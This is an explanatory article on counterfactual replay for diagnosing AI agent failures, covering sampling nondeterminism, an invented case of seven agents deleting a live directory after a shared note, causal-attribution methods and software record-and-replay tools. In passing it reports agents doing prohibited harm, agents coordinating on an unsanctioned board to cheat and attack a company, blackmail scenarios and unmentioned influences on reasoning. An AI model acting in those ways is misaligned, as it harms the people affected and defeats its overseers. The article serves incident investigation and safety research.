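# Counterfactual replay of AI agent episodes and the obstacle of nondeterministic inference

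## What does it mean to replay an agent's episode with one input removed?

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding out why an AI agent did what it did. Investigators use the stored record to restore a run to a chosen moment, change one of the agent's inputs, and let the same agent continue from there. If they remove a suspicious message and the agent does the same damage anyway, the damage probably did not depend on the message. The method is awkward to carry out, mainly because a language model often gives different answers to the same text.

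### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model plus a program that connects it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a text containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message and no tool request.

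An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from its first instruction to its last action. The *context* is everything the model receives at one step, including earlier steps and tool results. The *log* is the stored record of what the model received, what it produced and what its tools returned during the episode.

Codex sends the full history with every request, and each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the old one. This helps with replay because an investigator who has the context from step 40 has nearly everything the model had to go on at that step. Parts of the context may be unreadable, though. OpenAI's servers return the model's reasoning between steps in encrypted form, and when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item.

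### From scores to words

Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. To produce the next token, the model calculates a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how widely the probabilities spread. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four candidate next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (Each token here stands for a whole action; real ones are usually shorter.)

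| Candidate token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software still has to pick a token. With *sampling*, it uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a token in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, any draw below 0.637 makes the agent look up the order, while a draw of 0.7 makes it escalate the case. With *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so it needs no random number. Systems that accept a temperature of 0 generally treat it as greedy decoding or something close to it.

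The random numbers come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the *seed*. The same seed, probabilities and order of draws give the same tokens, so even sampled text is repeatable in principle. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same tokens if the probabilities shift slightly between runs, which can happen on shared servers depending on which other requests the server is processing.

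Each token the software picks joins the context, and the model computes everything after it from the longer text. A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change an agent's tool call, which brings back a different result and so changes the next context. Two runs with identical inputs can therefore end very differently. Anyone who removes an input and sees a new ending has to rule out the possibility that the ending would have changed anyway.

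### An invented example: seven servers and a note

In an invented example, a company runs seven copies of one coding agent, each managing a different server. An operator gives all seven the same instruction: "Disk space is low. Clear out old releases that we no longer need." The copies can read and write a shared file of working notes. Every server has a directory named release-old that, despite its name, still serves customers.

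One copy deletes the directory on its own server and then writes in the shared file: "release-old is left over from the last version. Safe to delete, frees 40 GB." Over the next hour, the other six copies read the note and delete release-old on their servers too.

The six later deletions could be *contagion*, meaning that one agent's output, here the note, caused the others' behaviour. They could also have a *common cause*, a trigger that acted on each copy separately. All seven copies run on the same model and had the same vague instruction and misleading directory name, so they might well have made the same mistake with an empty notes file. The first copy made it with no note to read, so the instruction can sometimes be enough, but this doesn't show that it would have been enough six more times. The note may also have changed what some copies did and made no difference to the rest.

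The company needs to know whether the cause was contagion or the instruction, because the remedies differ. It would restrict or screen the shared file to stop contagion, but that would achieve nothing if the instruction was to blame. In that case, the operator should rewrite the instruction.

Contagion between agents is a realistic worry. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fragment of an unsafe run as work in progress and told them to continue. Across the four model set-ups tested, the agents did prohibited harm in 40–95% of cases, against 0–5% on normal tasks. Those rates do not carry over to the seven servers, because half-finished work in an agent's own history influences it much more strongly than a note in a file. But agents also take up plain claims from one another. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics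 of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), how readily they did so depended on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and what the agent already believed.

The same puzzle has come up outside the laboratory. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. How so many agents first converged on one board is a separate question. Wu and colleagues note that the convergence alone is compatible with several explanations, including an unrecognised channel between the agents, common task inputs and independent discovery.

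### Why reading the logs does not settle it

Suppose an investigator reads all seven logs. Six show the instruction, then the note, then the deletion, which is what both explanations predict. Only the first copy had the instruction without the note, and one case is too few for a good comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the general point that someone who labels a failure by reading the finished transcript cannot tell its cause from something that happened alongside it.

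The agents' own explanations don't reliably show what caused their actions. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that two runs can make identical tool calls for different reasons, and that a stated reason may be a rationalisation after the fact. A copy that wrote "removing release-old, as per the shared notes" just before the deletion might have deleted it without the note, and a copy could also follow the note without mentioning it.

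Another option is to have a second model read the log and name the step that went wrong. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task, is about 14%. He also notes that the agent usually settles on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Newer models may well do better on the benchmark, but on the seven servers they would still be reading six copies of the same ambiguous sequence.

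### Taking the note out

Investigators can instead run the case that is missing from the logs. They choose one of the six copies and find the step at which it asked to open the shared file, say step 14. They restore the server and the shared file to their state at that moment and load the context from the log. They delete only the note from the file, then let the agent continue. The tool returns the file's text without the note, and the model produces its next output from a context that differs from the original only in that respect.

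The steps up to the request at step 14 are the *prefix*, which the investigators keep as recorded. Everything after that is the *continuation*, which the model and the tools generate anew. The investigators want to know whether the agent deletes release-old again.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the comparison as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅])

where τ is the episode, e is the event under suspicion, the arrow to ∅ stands for removing it, and U is a score for the outcome. In the invented case, e is the note, and U is 1 if the agent deletes the directory and 0 if it does not. A ΔU of 1 means that the deletion disappeared along with the note, and a ΔU of 0 means that it happened regardless.

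A single pair of runs can easily mislead, since sampling alone might have produced the different ending. Shah's software runs the continuation many times after each change and measures the share of runs that end badly. If the agent rarely deletes the directory once the note is removed, the note mattered, but if deletions remain about as frequent, the common-cause explanation looks right.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history to be supported by a test of this kind that was actually run, or by an estimator validated against such tests. Few researchers run these tests. In a census of 41 papers on agent failures, one coder found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other coder found three.

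### Three operations that share a name

"Replay" is a slippery word here. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls it overloaded, and people use it for at least three different operations.

Playing back a log means serving each stored output in turn, without calling the model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) played back six recorded incidents, including the removal of a production file, and got identical results in 20 repetitions. The incidents used simulated models, so this tested only the playback machinery. Playback is useful for inspecting what happened, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. When Chawla and Koul served every step from the record, their test gave the same verdict on a faulty tool and on the repaired version, because the tool's code never ran. The note raises the same problem, because the log contains the model's response to a file with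 the note in it but no response to a file without it.

Re-running from the start means giving the agent its original task again and running every step live. This produces new behaviour, but it also regenerates the thirteen steps before the agent asked for the file, and some re-runs might never open the file. If the ending changes, the missing note is only one of many possible reasons.

Restoring a midpoint and continuing avoids that, because the prefix stays fixed. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems at temperature 0. Re-running from the start reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, while restoring the recorded prefix and running live from there reproduced it 81% of the time. Even with the prefix restored, only 52% of the failures recurred in all three attempts.

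Counterfactual replay restores an agent's episode to a midpoint, changes one thing and continues from there. Product documentation does not always use "replay" this way. For LangGraph, its software for building agents, LangChain uses "replay" to mean resuming from a saved checkpoint as it was and "fork" to mean resuming with a modified state. In both cases the later model calls run again and may return something different. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for agents that undo their own mistakes. The mechanism takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log, restores the files from a checkpoint and generates everything after that point again.

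Restoring an episode to a midpoint already works at scale in test environments. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 midpoints just after an agent's error and ran 5,760 continuations from them with 12 models. In most of those continuations, a model continued from a different model's history, which suits a comparison of how well models recover. To explain a particular deletion, however, an investigator has to continue the same agent.

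### What stands in the way

The model may respond differently when given the same input. The failures that did not recur for Luan and colleagues were at temperature 0, where every run might be expected to match. Investigators cannot always set the temperature to 0. According to LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default.

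It may not be possible to restore the agent's surroundings, because databases and websites change. Without the note, the agent may also run commands that it never ran the first time, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a list of recorded tool replies is then not enough. Snapshots can also look complete when they aren't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots whose digital fingerprints matched exactly, but under one setting 9 of 24 still diverged from the live run because the snapshots had left out the position of a random-number stream.

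The records needed for a replay may not exist, or investigators may be unable to use them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The service returns an error if a user has edited the history that came before a block of the model's encrypted reasoning. The user can get past the error by dropping the reasoning. Cutting the note out of a longer history would trigger the error, but removing it at the moment the agent first reads it should not, since the restored context contains no reasoning from after that point. On both models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can have the model read it. An outside investigator with a perfect copy of the log would therefore be replaying an agent with part of its context missing.

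## What exactly is removed, and what does the comparison measure?

Investigators can remove the note from the shared file in several ways, which don't all test the same thing. They can delete the text, replace it with something harmless, correct it, or keep the words and change the apparent author. They also have to choose how far back to start the replay and whether to let the other agents react.

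### Ways of taking the note out

Deletion is the obvious choice, but it also shortens the file. If the entries are numbered, the investigators must either renumber the rest or leave a gap. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), a study of agents that share a message board, describes both practices. Renumbering alters text that was meant to stay fixed, while a gap could lead the agent to infer that something is missing.

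Neutral text of the same length avoids both problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much the length matters. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, scores rose by 0.068, so the shorter context didn't cause the improvement.

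Replacing a passage with neutral text can still remove something useful. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the short replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. A replacement can also remove several claims at once. The note about release-old contains three: that the directory is left over, that it is safe to delete, and that deleting it frees 40 GB. If blanking the whole note stops the deletions, any of these claims might have been responsible for them.

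Investigators could make a more selective change by correcting "safe to delete" to "still in use" and leaving the rest. But this adds a warning that nobody wrote at the time. An agent that would have deleted the directory without any note might spare it because of the warning.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort such edits into four classes.

| Class | What investigators change | Applied to the note |
|---|---|---|
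| Healed history | They repair errors in place or substitute a correct history | The note says that release-old is in use |
| Provenance swap | They keep the words and change the stated source | The same note appears to come from the operator |
| Length-matched synthetic history | They substitute inert or idealised text of equal length | An equally long note about something harmless |
| Counterfactual injection | They insert an error where none occurred | An agent that had an empty file now finds the note |

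Plain deletion is not on the list, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept it as evidence. Unlike the other methods, injection adds the note to a clean run, which shows whether the note is enough to make an agent go wrong. Removing the note shows whether the agent would have gone wrong without it.

### The same words from a different source

Changing only a statement's source can have a large effect. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model failed to correct it unprompted. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the statement appeared only where they had planted it. In the others, they added a byte-for-byte copy as a user's message, a tool's reply or an entry in the system's memory.

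The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each, and measured how often the model explicitly named the false statement and rejected it. The most effective label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the 12 combinations. The largest rise was for Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles, from 0% to 93%.

The relabelled statement was an extra copy, so the repetition might have drawn the model's attention. Chen and colleagues checked this by adding the second copy inside the model's own reasoning. The rise was only 6.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the effect came from setting the statement apart. On one model, unlabelled tags around it produced a rise of 23 points, and the memory label added another 30.

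These were fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the relabelling mostly changed whether they pointed out the error, with little effect on their final answers. A second experiment is closer to the case of the seven servers. One model adopted a false statement about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for outside statements to 70%. If the company's standing instructions tell its agents to rely on the shared file, those instructions may affect the agents as much as the note does.

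This also applies to other kinds of edit. The agent received the note as a tool's reply, so any replacement should arrive as a tool's reply. If the investigators put the replacement in a user's message, they change both the wording and the source and can't tell which change mattered.

### What the agent has seen and what has already happened

At step 14 the agent has asked for the file but hasn't read it, so the note has not yet affected anything on that server. If the investigators start at step 20 instead, the agent has already read the note and, relying on it, edited the web server's settings so that nothing points to release-old. The investigators can cut the note from the agent's context, but the altered settings will remain.

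The visible history and the state of the world are therefore two separate things to restore. Write P(h, w) for the chance that the agent deletes the directory, given the history h that it sees and the world w in which it continues. A subscript 1 means "as it was with the note", and 0 means "as it would have been without it". Then:

Direct effect = P(h₁, w₁) − P(h₀, w₁)

Total effect = P(h₁, w₁) − P(h₀, w₀)

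Editing only the history gives the direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent sees, with the world left as it is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that investigators who want the total effect must either fork the run before the event or change the history and the world together.

The direct and total effects can differ a great deal. Suppose the agent deletes the directory in 90% of runs when nothing changes, in 70% when only the note is removed from its context, and in 15% when the settings are also restored. The direct effect is 20 points and the total effect is 75. Reporting only the direct effect would greatly understate the note's influence, most of which came through the settings file.

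Cutting the note at step 20 also creates a situation that no real run would have produced. The agent sees that it has changed settings for no visible reason, and it may behave oddly. The direct effect is still worth measuring if the company wants to know whether cleaning an agent's context halfway through a task would help. The total effect is usually the right measure for working out what caused the damage.

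The environment an agent inherits can by itself greatly affect how well the agent performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each stage began from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the code left from earlier stages.

### Copies that outlast the original

Starting the replay late causes problems even if the agent has not touched the server. After reading the note, the agent may repeat the claim in its reasoning, put it in a plan, save it to long-term memory or write it to another file. The software may also include the claim in a summary when it shortens the context. Deleting the original note at step 20 does not remove any of these copies.

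Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how much a partial clean-up achieves. They planted an error at turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation with a chatbot that kept a long-term memory, and repaired the damage shortly before turn 6. Restoring the dialogue but not the memory removed 27.5% of the error's remaining influence. Restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and other memory systems would give different proportions. The error also faded faster from the chatbot's ordinary answers than from its memory, so an investigator who no longer saw it in the conversation could easily think it had gone from memory too.

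Searching for copies of an input will not find all its effects, because the input can steer an agent's reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. For 40 questions, they selected a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted increasingly long portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Similarly, the note might influence an agent's plan even if the plan doesn't contain the words "safe to delete".

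Rewriting the agent's reasoning by hand to remove any mention of the note is also risky. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects.

They also found that a model often restates an idea after someone deletes that idea from its reasoning. In the server example, what this means depends on where the replay starts. If the investigators cut the note at step 20 and the agent then writes "release-old looks unused", it may be drawing on a leftover trace. If it writes the same thing after a restart from step 14, it has reached the idea without the note, which is evidence for a common cause. This is a strong reason to start the replay before the agent first reads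 the note.

### Two suspects and four sets of runs

The company has two possible causes to test, the note and the vague instruction, so it needs to vary both. Suppose the investigators restart one copy from step 14 and do 20 runs under each of four conditions, or *arms*. They change nothing in the first arm, remove the note in the second, clarify the instruction in the third, and do both in the fourth.

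Investigators who suspect that a vague instruction caused the damage can't test this by deleting the instruction, since the agent would have no task. They must clarify it instead. "Do not delete release-old" would prevent the damage whatever had caused it, so it wouldn't test whether the vagueness was responsible. "Delete only releases that no running service uses" removes the vagueness without telling the agent which release to keep.

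When nothing is removed, the agent deletes the directory in 12 of the 20 runs. The table uses invented numbers to show four patterns that might follow.

| Pattern | Intact | Note removed | Instruction clarified | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the note matters | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| B: the instruction matters | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| C: both are needed | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D: either is enough | 12 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

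Pattern A supports contagion, since only removing the note makes much difference. In pattern B, only clarifying the instruction makes much difference, which supports a common cause. Three deletions still occur in pattern A without the note, so some of the six real deletions might have happened anyway.

In pattern C, deletions fall both when the note is removed and when the vague instruction is replaced with a clear one. Most of the deletions therefore required both the vague instruction, which left room for the mistake, and the note, which pointed to a target. Contagion and the common trigger worked together, and the company could have prevented most of the deletions by fixing either one.

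The two falls in pattern C, 9 and 10 deletions, add up to 19, more than the 12 deletions there were to begin with. Shah describes the same double counting in failures that need two wrong steps, where each step looks fully responsible. The falls are therefore not shares of the blame, and Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide it.

The fourth arm makes it possible to put a number on how the two causes combine:

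Interaction = intact − note removed − instruction clarified + both changed

This gives 0 for patterns A and B, 8 for pattern C and −10 for pattern D. A positive number means the causes depend on each other, and a negative one means they overlap. Xiao and colleagues made the same calculation for errors that spread through memory and through the user's next question, and got mostly negative or near-zero values. They suggest that once an error has entered by one route, the other adds little. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses a similar four-way replay to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The four replays combine keeping or masking the user's request with keeping or cleaning the tool's reply.

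Investigators should decide beforehand how large a fall in the rate of the behavior counts as an effect. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* requires the rate after a deletion to be at most half the intact rate, with no overlap between the two 95% confidence intervals. If the behavior occurs in 3 of 20 runs with the deletion and 12 of 20 intact runs, the result narrowly passes or fails depending on the formula used for the intervals, so 20 runs per arm is not many.

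### When neither removal changes anything

Pattern D is the easiest to misread. An investigator who tried only the two single changes would see 12 and 11 deletions and might rule out both causes. The same thing can happen with two notes. Suppose another copy had added "Confirmed, release-old is unused" below the first note, and either note is enough to persuade the agent. If investigators remove only one, the other still persuades it, so they have to remove both. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of financial agents, calls this by its usual name, *overdetermination*.

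The single removals fail because they apply the *but-for test* from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies much the same test to agents, holding a step responsible if replacing it and re-running everything after it changes the outcome. The test works well when there is one cause or when several causes are all necessary, but it fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome.

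Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of a particular event, that can handle backups. It describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it to three conditions. A set of facts X caused an outcome if:

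1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X makes the outcome disappear, perhaps while certain other facts W stay frozen as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty and X is a single fact, this is the but-for test. Halpern's example is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either would have been enough, removing only one does not prevent the fire, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each *part* of a cause. The two notes fit the second case. Under the earlier versions of the definition, each note would be a cause in its own right, because those versions allow investigators to suppose that the other note was absent.

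Freezing facts is most useful when a backup never came into play. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. The definition still counts her throw as a cause because it freezes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact frozen, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

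A replay can do the same. Suppose the second note was in a handover file that the agent would have opened later, but the agent deleted the directory first. If the investigators remove only the first note, the agent goes on to read the handover file and deletes the directory anyway. They should add an arm that also removes the first note but keeps the handover file unread, as it was in the original run, for instance by hiding the second note. If the deletions stop, the first note was the cause and the second was an unused backup. This test requires a log of which files the agent opened. Halpern and Pearl stress that any causal claim is relative to a model, and investigators can't distinguish the two notes' roles in a model with no variable for "opened the handover file".

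*AUDITA* (2026) applies Halpern's version to incidents involving several agents. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, like the unused second note, and then gives each remaining cause a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of facts that have to change, and |W| is the number that have to stay frozen. If either of two notes would have been sufficient alone, they form a joint cause with a degree of 1/2. If the note and the vague instruction were both necessary, each has a degree of 1, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1. But the definition assumes fixed equations, and an agent that deletes the directory in 12 out of 20 runs doesn't follow a fixed equation, so investigators have to apply the logic to rates.

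Checking every combination of messages quickly takes too many runs. Ten suspicious messages can be removed in 1,023 combinations, which at 20 runs each means 20,460 runs. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* instead uses a short list of deletions: a selected set of messages, a whole group, the strongest single message and a random choice for comparison. If deleting the group lowers the rate of bad behaviour but deleting the strongest message does not, redundancy is a likely reason. Even when deleting a set lowers the rate, this does not prove that every message in the set was necessary.

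### One agent or the whole group

The replays described so far re-run one copy while keeping the other agents' messages as recorded. This takes relatively little compute and suits the question of why a particular agent acted.

But the recorded messages may not fit the new run. If a second copy wrote "Confirmed" only because it had read the first note, that message should disappear along with the note. Li and colleagues had the same problem because they kept the user's messages as recorded, so their results don't account for how a real user would have responded to different replies.

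The alternative is to change one thing and let every agent react. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) did this with 30 games in which language-model players try to work out one another's hidden roles. It restored each game to the start of a day, rewrote one player's speech, and regenerated all the players' later responses. The altered and unaltered replays shared a cache of everything before the first rewritten speech, which reduced noise. The study avoided rewriting the speech of all players but one, because the replays would then have shared very little and become noisier and more expensive.

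Re-running the group measures the total effect on the group but doesn't show which agents passed it on. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it. A different recommendation might lead to a better result only because it prompts the clinician to step in. To isolate the clinician's part, they keep the AI's original actions but have the clinician act as he or she would have if the AI had made the other recommendation and then been free to respond to the clinician.

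For the seven servers, the two kinds of replay could give results that seem to conflict. Replaying each of the six copies alone might show that the note caused the deletions. Yet if the investigators re-ran the whole fleet without that note, another copy might make the same mistake, write a similar note and set off the same chain. Both results would be correct, because the note could have caused the deletions even if removing it would have prevented very few of them. To test for contagion in general, the investigators should therefore block the whole channel rather than remove one message, by re-running all seven copies with a notes file that shows each copy only its own entries.

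## How do engineers replay ordinary programs and distributed systems?

Investigators need a way to hold part of a past run fixed, whether they replay one copy or the whole fleet. Engineers have worked on this since the 1980s, mostly to catch bugs that appear in one run of a program but not the next. Their method, *record and replay*, saves enough information during a run to repeat it later as many times as they like.

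### What goes into the recording

Most steps in a program give the same result whenever they get the same inputs. Engineers therefore draw a boundary around the program, record only the inputs that cross it, and feed them back during replay. Suppose a clean-up program reads the clock, lists the files in a folder and deletes those older than seven days. The recording needs only the clock reading and the list. With these, the program will pick the same files even if someone replays it a month later.

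In symbols, let sₜ be everything inside the boundary at step t, and xₜ the next thing to come in from outside. The program F then computes

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ)

If a program's starting state and all its inputs are the same, every later state is the same too. The inputs include file contents, network messages, random numbers and scheduling, which is when the operating system switches between tasks.

The choice of boundary affects how much must be recorded. *Record-And-Replay In Virtual Machines* (O'Callahan, 2007) discussed a VMware product that recorded an entire simulated computer. VMware reported a slowdown of about 5% and a log that grew by 2 MB a minute. The log stayed small because the disk was inside the boundary, so the data read from files didn't have to be recorded. If the boundary encloses only one program, the recording has to include the files that the program reads. *Lightweight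 Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes a scheme that records only the order in which a program's threads (parts that run side by side) run and the messages between them. The scheme adds little overhead but removes only some of the variation between runs.

### How rr does it

rr is a free debugging tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that its boundary lies between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a *system call*, whenever it wants to do something like read a file. In the basic design, rr handles a file read as follows:

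1. The program makes the system call. The kernel pauses the program and notifies rr.
2. rr lets the kernel read the file, then saves the data that the kernel returned.
3. During replay, rr runs the program up to the same instruction, skips the call and writes the saved data into the program's memory.

If a program opened a file while rr was recording, the replay doesn't open it again. rr reproduces the program's memory almost perfectly but very little of the kernel's state, so a program that deleted a directory during recording won't delete it again during replay.

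Pausing at every call is slow. When O'Callahan and colleagues recorded a program that copied files, it took about 25 times as long as usual. They then added code inside the recorded program that saves the results of common calls without a pause, which reduced the time to less than four times the usual. Storing file data as clones, which take up no extra space until someone changes the original, reduced it further to 1.49 times.

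Threads are harder to handle because when two threads on separate processor cores write to the same place in memory, the result depends on which writes first, and that can change from run to run. rr avoids this by running one thread at a time and recording when it switches between them. To switch at exactly the same point in the replay, rr needs a reliable measure of the program's progress. The processor's instruction count isn't reliable enough because it can vary, for example by counting an interrupted instruction twice. On Intel chips rr instead counts conditional branches, the points where a program can take one of two paths, and also checks the contents of the processor's registers. The processor reports the count late, often by dozens of instructions, so rr schedules the report early and then advances carefully until the count and registers match the recording.

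O'Callahan and colleagues measured how long five workloads took on a four-core laptop, relative to a normal run.

| Workload | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Network test of the file-sharing software Samba | 1.57× | 1.23× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Building software with eight parallel jobs | 7.85× | 11.93× |

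The software build slows down so much partly because it normally uses several cores at once. Restricting it to one core makes it 3.36 times slower even without recording. The build also starts 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from the faster way of saving results. The other workloads slow down much less, and rr's website reports slowdowns as low as 1.2× on some Firefox tests.

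Running one thread at a time also changes a program's timing, so a bug may fail to appear under rr. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that varies the scheduling at random to expose such bugs. Recording truly parallel programs with low overhead remains difficult. O'Callahan (2017), in *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, called it a holy-grail problem and estimated that DoublePlay, one of the best attempts, would add at least 100% overhead to a program that makes good use of many cores.

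rr cannot follow memory that something outside the recording writes to, so it turns off programs' direct access to the graphics processor. Language models usually run on graphics processors, which means that rr would be no use for recording a model's own calculations. Some of its early restrictions have gone, however. The 2017 version could not run on ARM chips, whereas the current documentation for rr lists several that it supports, including Apple's M-series.

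### Keeping many machines in order

In a distributed system, one machine's output is another's input. *Replay Debugging for Distributed Applications* (Geels, Altekar and colleagues, 2006) describes liblog, a tool that saves the full contents of every message a program receives, so a developer can replay one machine without the others. The alternative is to regenerate the messages by replaying the senders too, but this fails if a sender kept no log or lost it.

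A developer who wants to replay several machines together also has to get the order of events right. The machines' clocks may disagree, and a message could seem to arrive before anyone sent it. liblog uses *Lamport clocks*, which are counters that travel with the messages. In the basic version, each machine keeps a number L and follows two rules:

- Before each event of its own, including sending a message: L ← L + 1
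- On receiving a message that carries the number m: L ← max(L, m) + 1

Suppose the seven copies did this and the shared file stored a number with each note. Copy A writes the note at 12. Copy B's counter is at 5 when B reads the note, so the counter jumps to 13, and B deletes its directory at 14. Copy C deletes its directory at 9. The note can't have influenced C's deletion, because anything that follows from the note must have a number above 12. But a higher number doesn't show influence, since copy D might delete its directory at 20 without having opened the file.

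liblog's counters advance at about the rate of each machine's own clock, which makes them easier to read, but they order events in the same way. They stop working if a message passes through a machine that doesn't run liblog, because the number gets lost on the way. An ordinary shared file would have the same effect. Unless it keeps the writer's number and passes it on to the reader, nothing connects the seven copies' counters.

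The logs were small for the programs Geels and colleagues had in mind. Their own programs, which route network traffic, produced 3–6 MB an hour, although a video service would produce far too much. One bug they found shows why the log has to include clock readings. A piece of code was meant to return the later of two times, but it read the clock once to compare them and again to return the answer. The time occasionally changed between the two readings, which made the answer wrong. The bug had gone unnoticed for months, but with the original clock readings the developers could reproduce it whenever they wanted.

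A year later, *Friday* (Geels, Altekar and colleagues) added a way to search all the replayed machines at once. Its main example is a data store spread over many machines, in which a user saves a value and later can't retrieve it. The developer replays the logs, pausing the replay whenever a machine passes on the save or retrieval request, and finds that different machines handled the two requests. The machines form a ring, and each should have a correct record of its neighbours, so she adds a check that runs whenever a machine updates that record. The check finds pairs of machines whose records of their neighbours conflict.

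On a live network this check would be slow and unreliable, because every machine would have to report each change to all the others. The replay runs all the machines on one computer. Replaying 62 of them on a single workstation took about three times as long as the original run, and the check on neighbours made the replay about 2.5 times slower again. Investigators could search the seven agents' logs in a similar way, for instance by stopping wherever text from the note first enters a copy's context, to learn when each copy read it.

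### Picking up after a crash

Some companies use replay to keep long jobs going when a machine fails. In Temporal, a *durable workflow engine*, a developer writes the job as ordinary code and puts every outside call, such as charging a customer's card, in a separate function called an *activity*. Temporal stores each activity's result in a history. If the machine crashes after thirteen activities have finished, another machine runs the code again from the first line. For those thirteen activities, Temporal returns the stored results instead of repeating the calls. The fourteenth activity has no stored result, so its call goes ahead.

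An agent fits this design well, with model calls and tool calls as activities. Crash recovery then closely resembles counterfactual replay with nothing removed, because the system takes the prefix from the record and runs the continuation live.

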